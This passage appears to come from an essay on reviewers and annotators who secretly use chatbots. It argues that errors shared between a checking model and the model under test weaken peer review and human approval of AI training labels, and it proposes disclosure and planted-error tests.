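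Concealment also hides who verified what. *AI is not a peer, so it can't do peer review*, an opinion piece in Times Higher Education, argues that once a reviewer quietly pastes in a machine-written report with few changes, it is hard to tell where human responsibility ends. An author who disputes a criticism expects the reviewer to know the reason for it, but a reviewer who copied it may have to ask the chatbot again and may get a different reason.

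Musgrave, by contrast, told his newsletter's readers that he had Claude Opus 5.5 review King and Worthington's paper, and he linked to both the prompt and the full result. Readers who notice the doubtful claim about the missing style test can check whether it came from Claude or from him. They also know that his verdict isn't independent of Claude's, because he read Claude's review before he published his own.

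Organisers can test the model a reviewer used and adjust for its known faults, but only if the reviewer discloses which model it was.

### Human approval of model outputs and training labels

The problem is harder for AI developers, because the answers they pay people to approve also come from a model. An approver who consults a chatbot is using one model to check another's answers for mistakes.

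A chatbot's general accuracy is then a poor guide to its value as a checker. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a second model that is also right 90% of the time checks its answers. If their errors are independent, the second model will be wrong on only ten of those 100 questions. If the error correlation is 0.5, it will be wrong on 55, and it will approve the answers where it makes the same mistake. An approver who has seen the chatbot answer nine questions in ten correctly would have no reason to expect so much overlap.

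Researchers have tested parts of this chain, but the whole of it remains an inference.

| Step | Evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| An approver secretly consults a model | Surveys and detection studies of reviewers and of crowd workers who write text | People who approve or label outputs do the same |
| The approver adopts the model's answer | The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, in which annotators openly saw suggestions | People who look for an answer in secret adopt at least as much of it |
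| The consulted model shares the mistakes of the model under test | Leaderboard questions and tests of models as judges | The same holds for the outputs that developers ask people to approve |
| Training on the resulting judgments makes a model worse | Small experiments with machine-written reviews | The effect is large enough to matter in commercial training |

The third step has the most direct support, since Goel and colleagues tested models as judges of other models. They also found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels improved more when the two models' knowledge differed more. Besides biasing tests, labels that annotators secretly copy from a similar model should therefore improve a strong model less than its developer expects.

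*When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) comes closest to testing the last step. The researchers trained AI reviewers on machine-written reviews, then used the reviews those models wrote for another round of training. The models' ratings bunched together, and their reviews of the same paper became more alike. Models already trained on machine-written reviews were also more susceptible when exposed to such reviews again. The experiment covered only two rounds of training, one family of models and scientific reviews. The researchers say that this loss of variety isn't inevitable and that more varied reviews aren't necessarily better.

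A chatbot may catch errors that a bored annotator would approve, so a developer might do well to provide one openly. The developer would then know which approvals had involved a model, and could choose a chatbot that makes different mistakes from the model under test. An annotator who uses a chatbot secretly will probably pick the most convenient one, which may be a version of the model they are supposed to check.

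A developer could test for this by planting errors in the approval queue, some typical of people and some that several models are known to make. Approvers who rely on a chatbot should miss more of the second kind than approvers who work alone.
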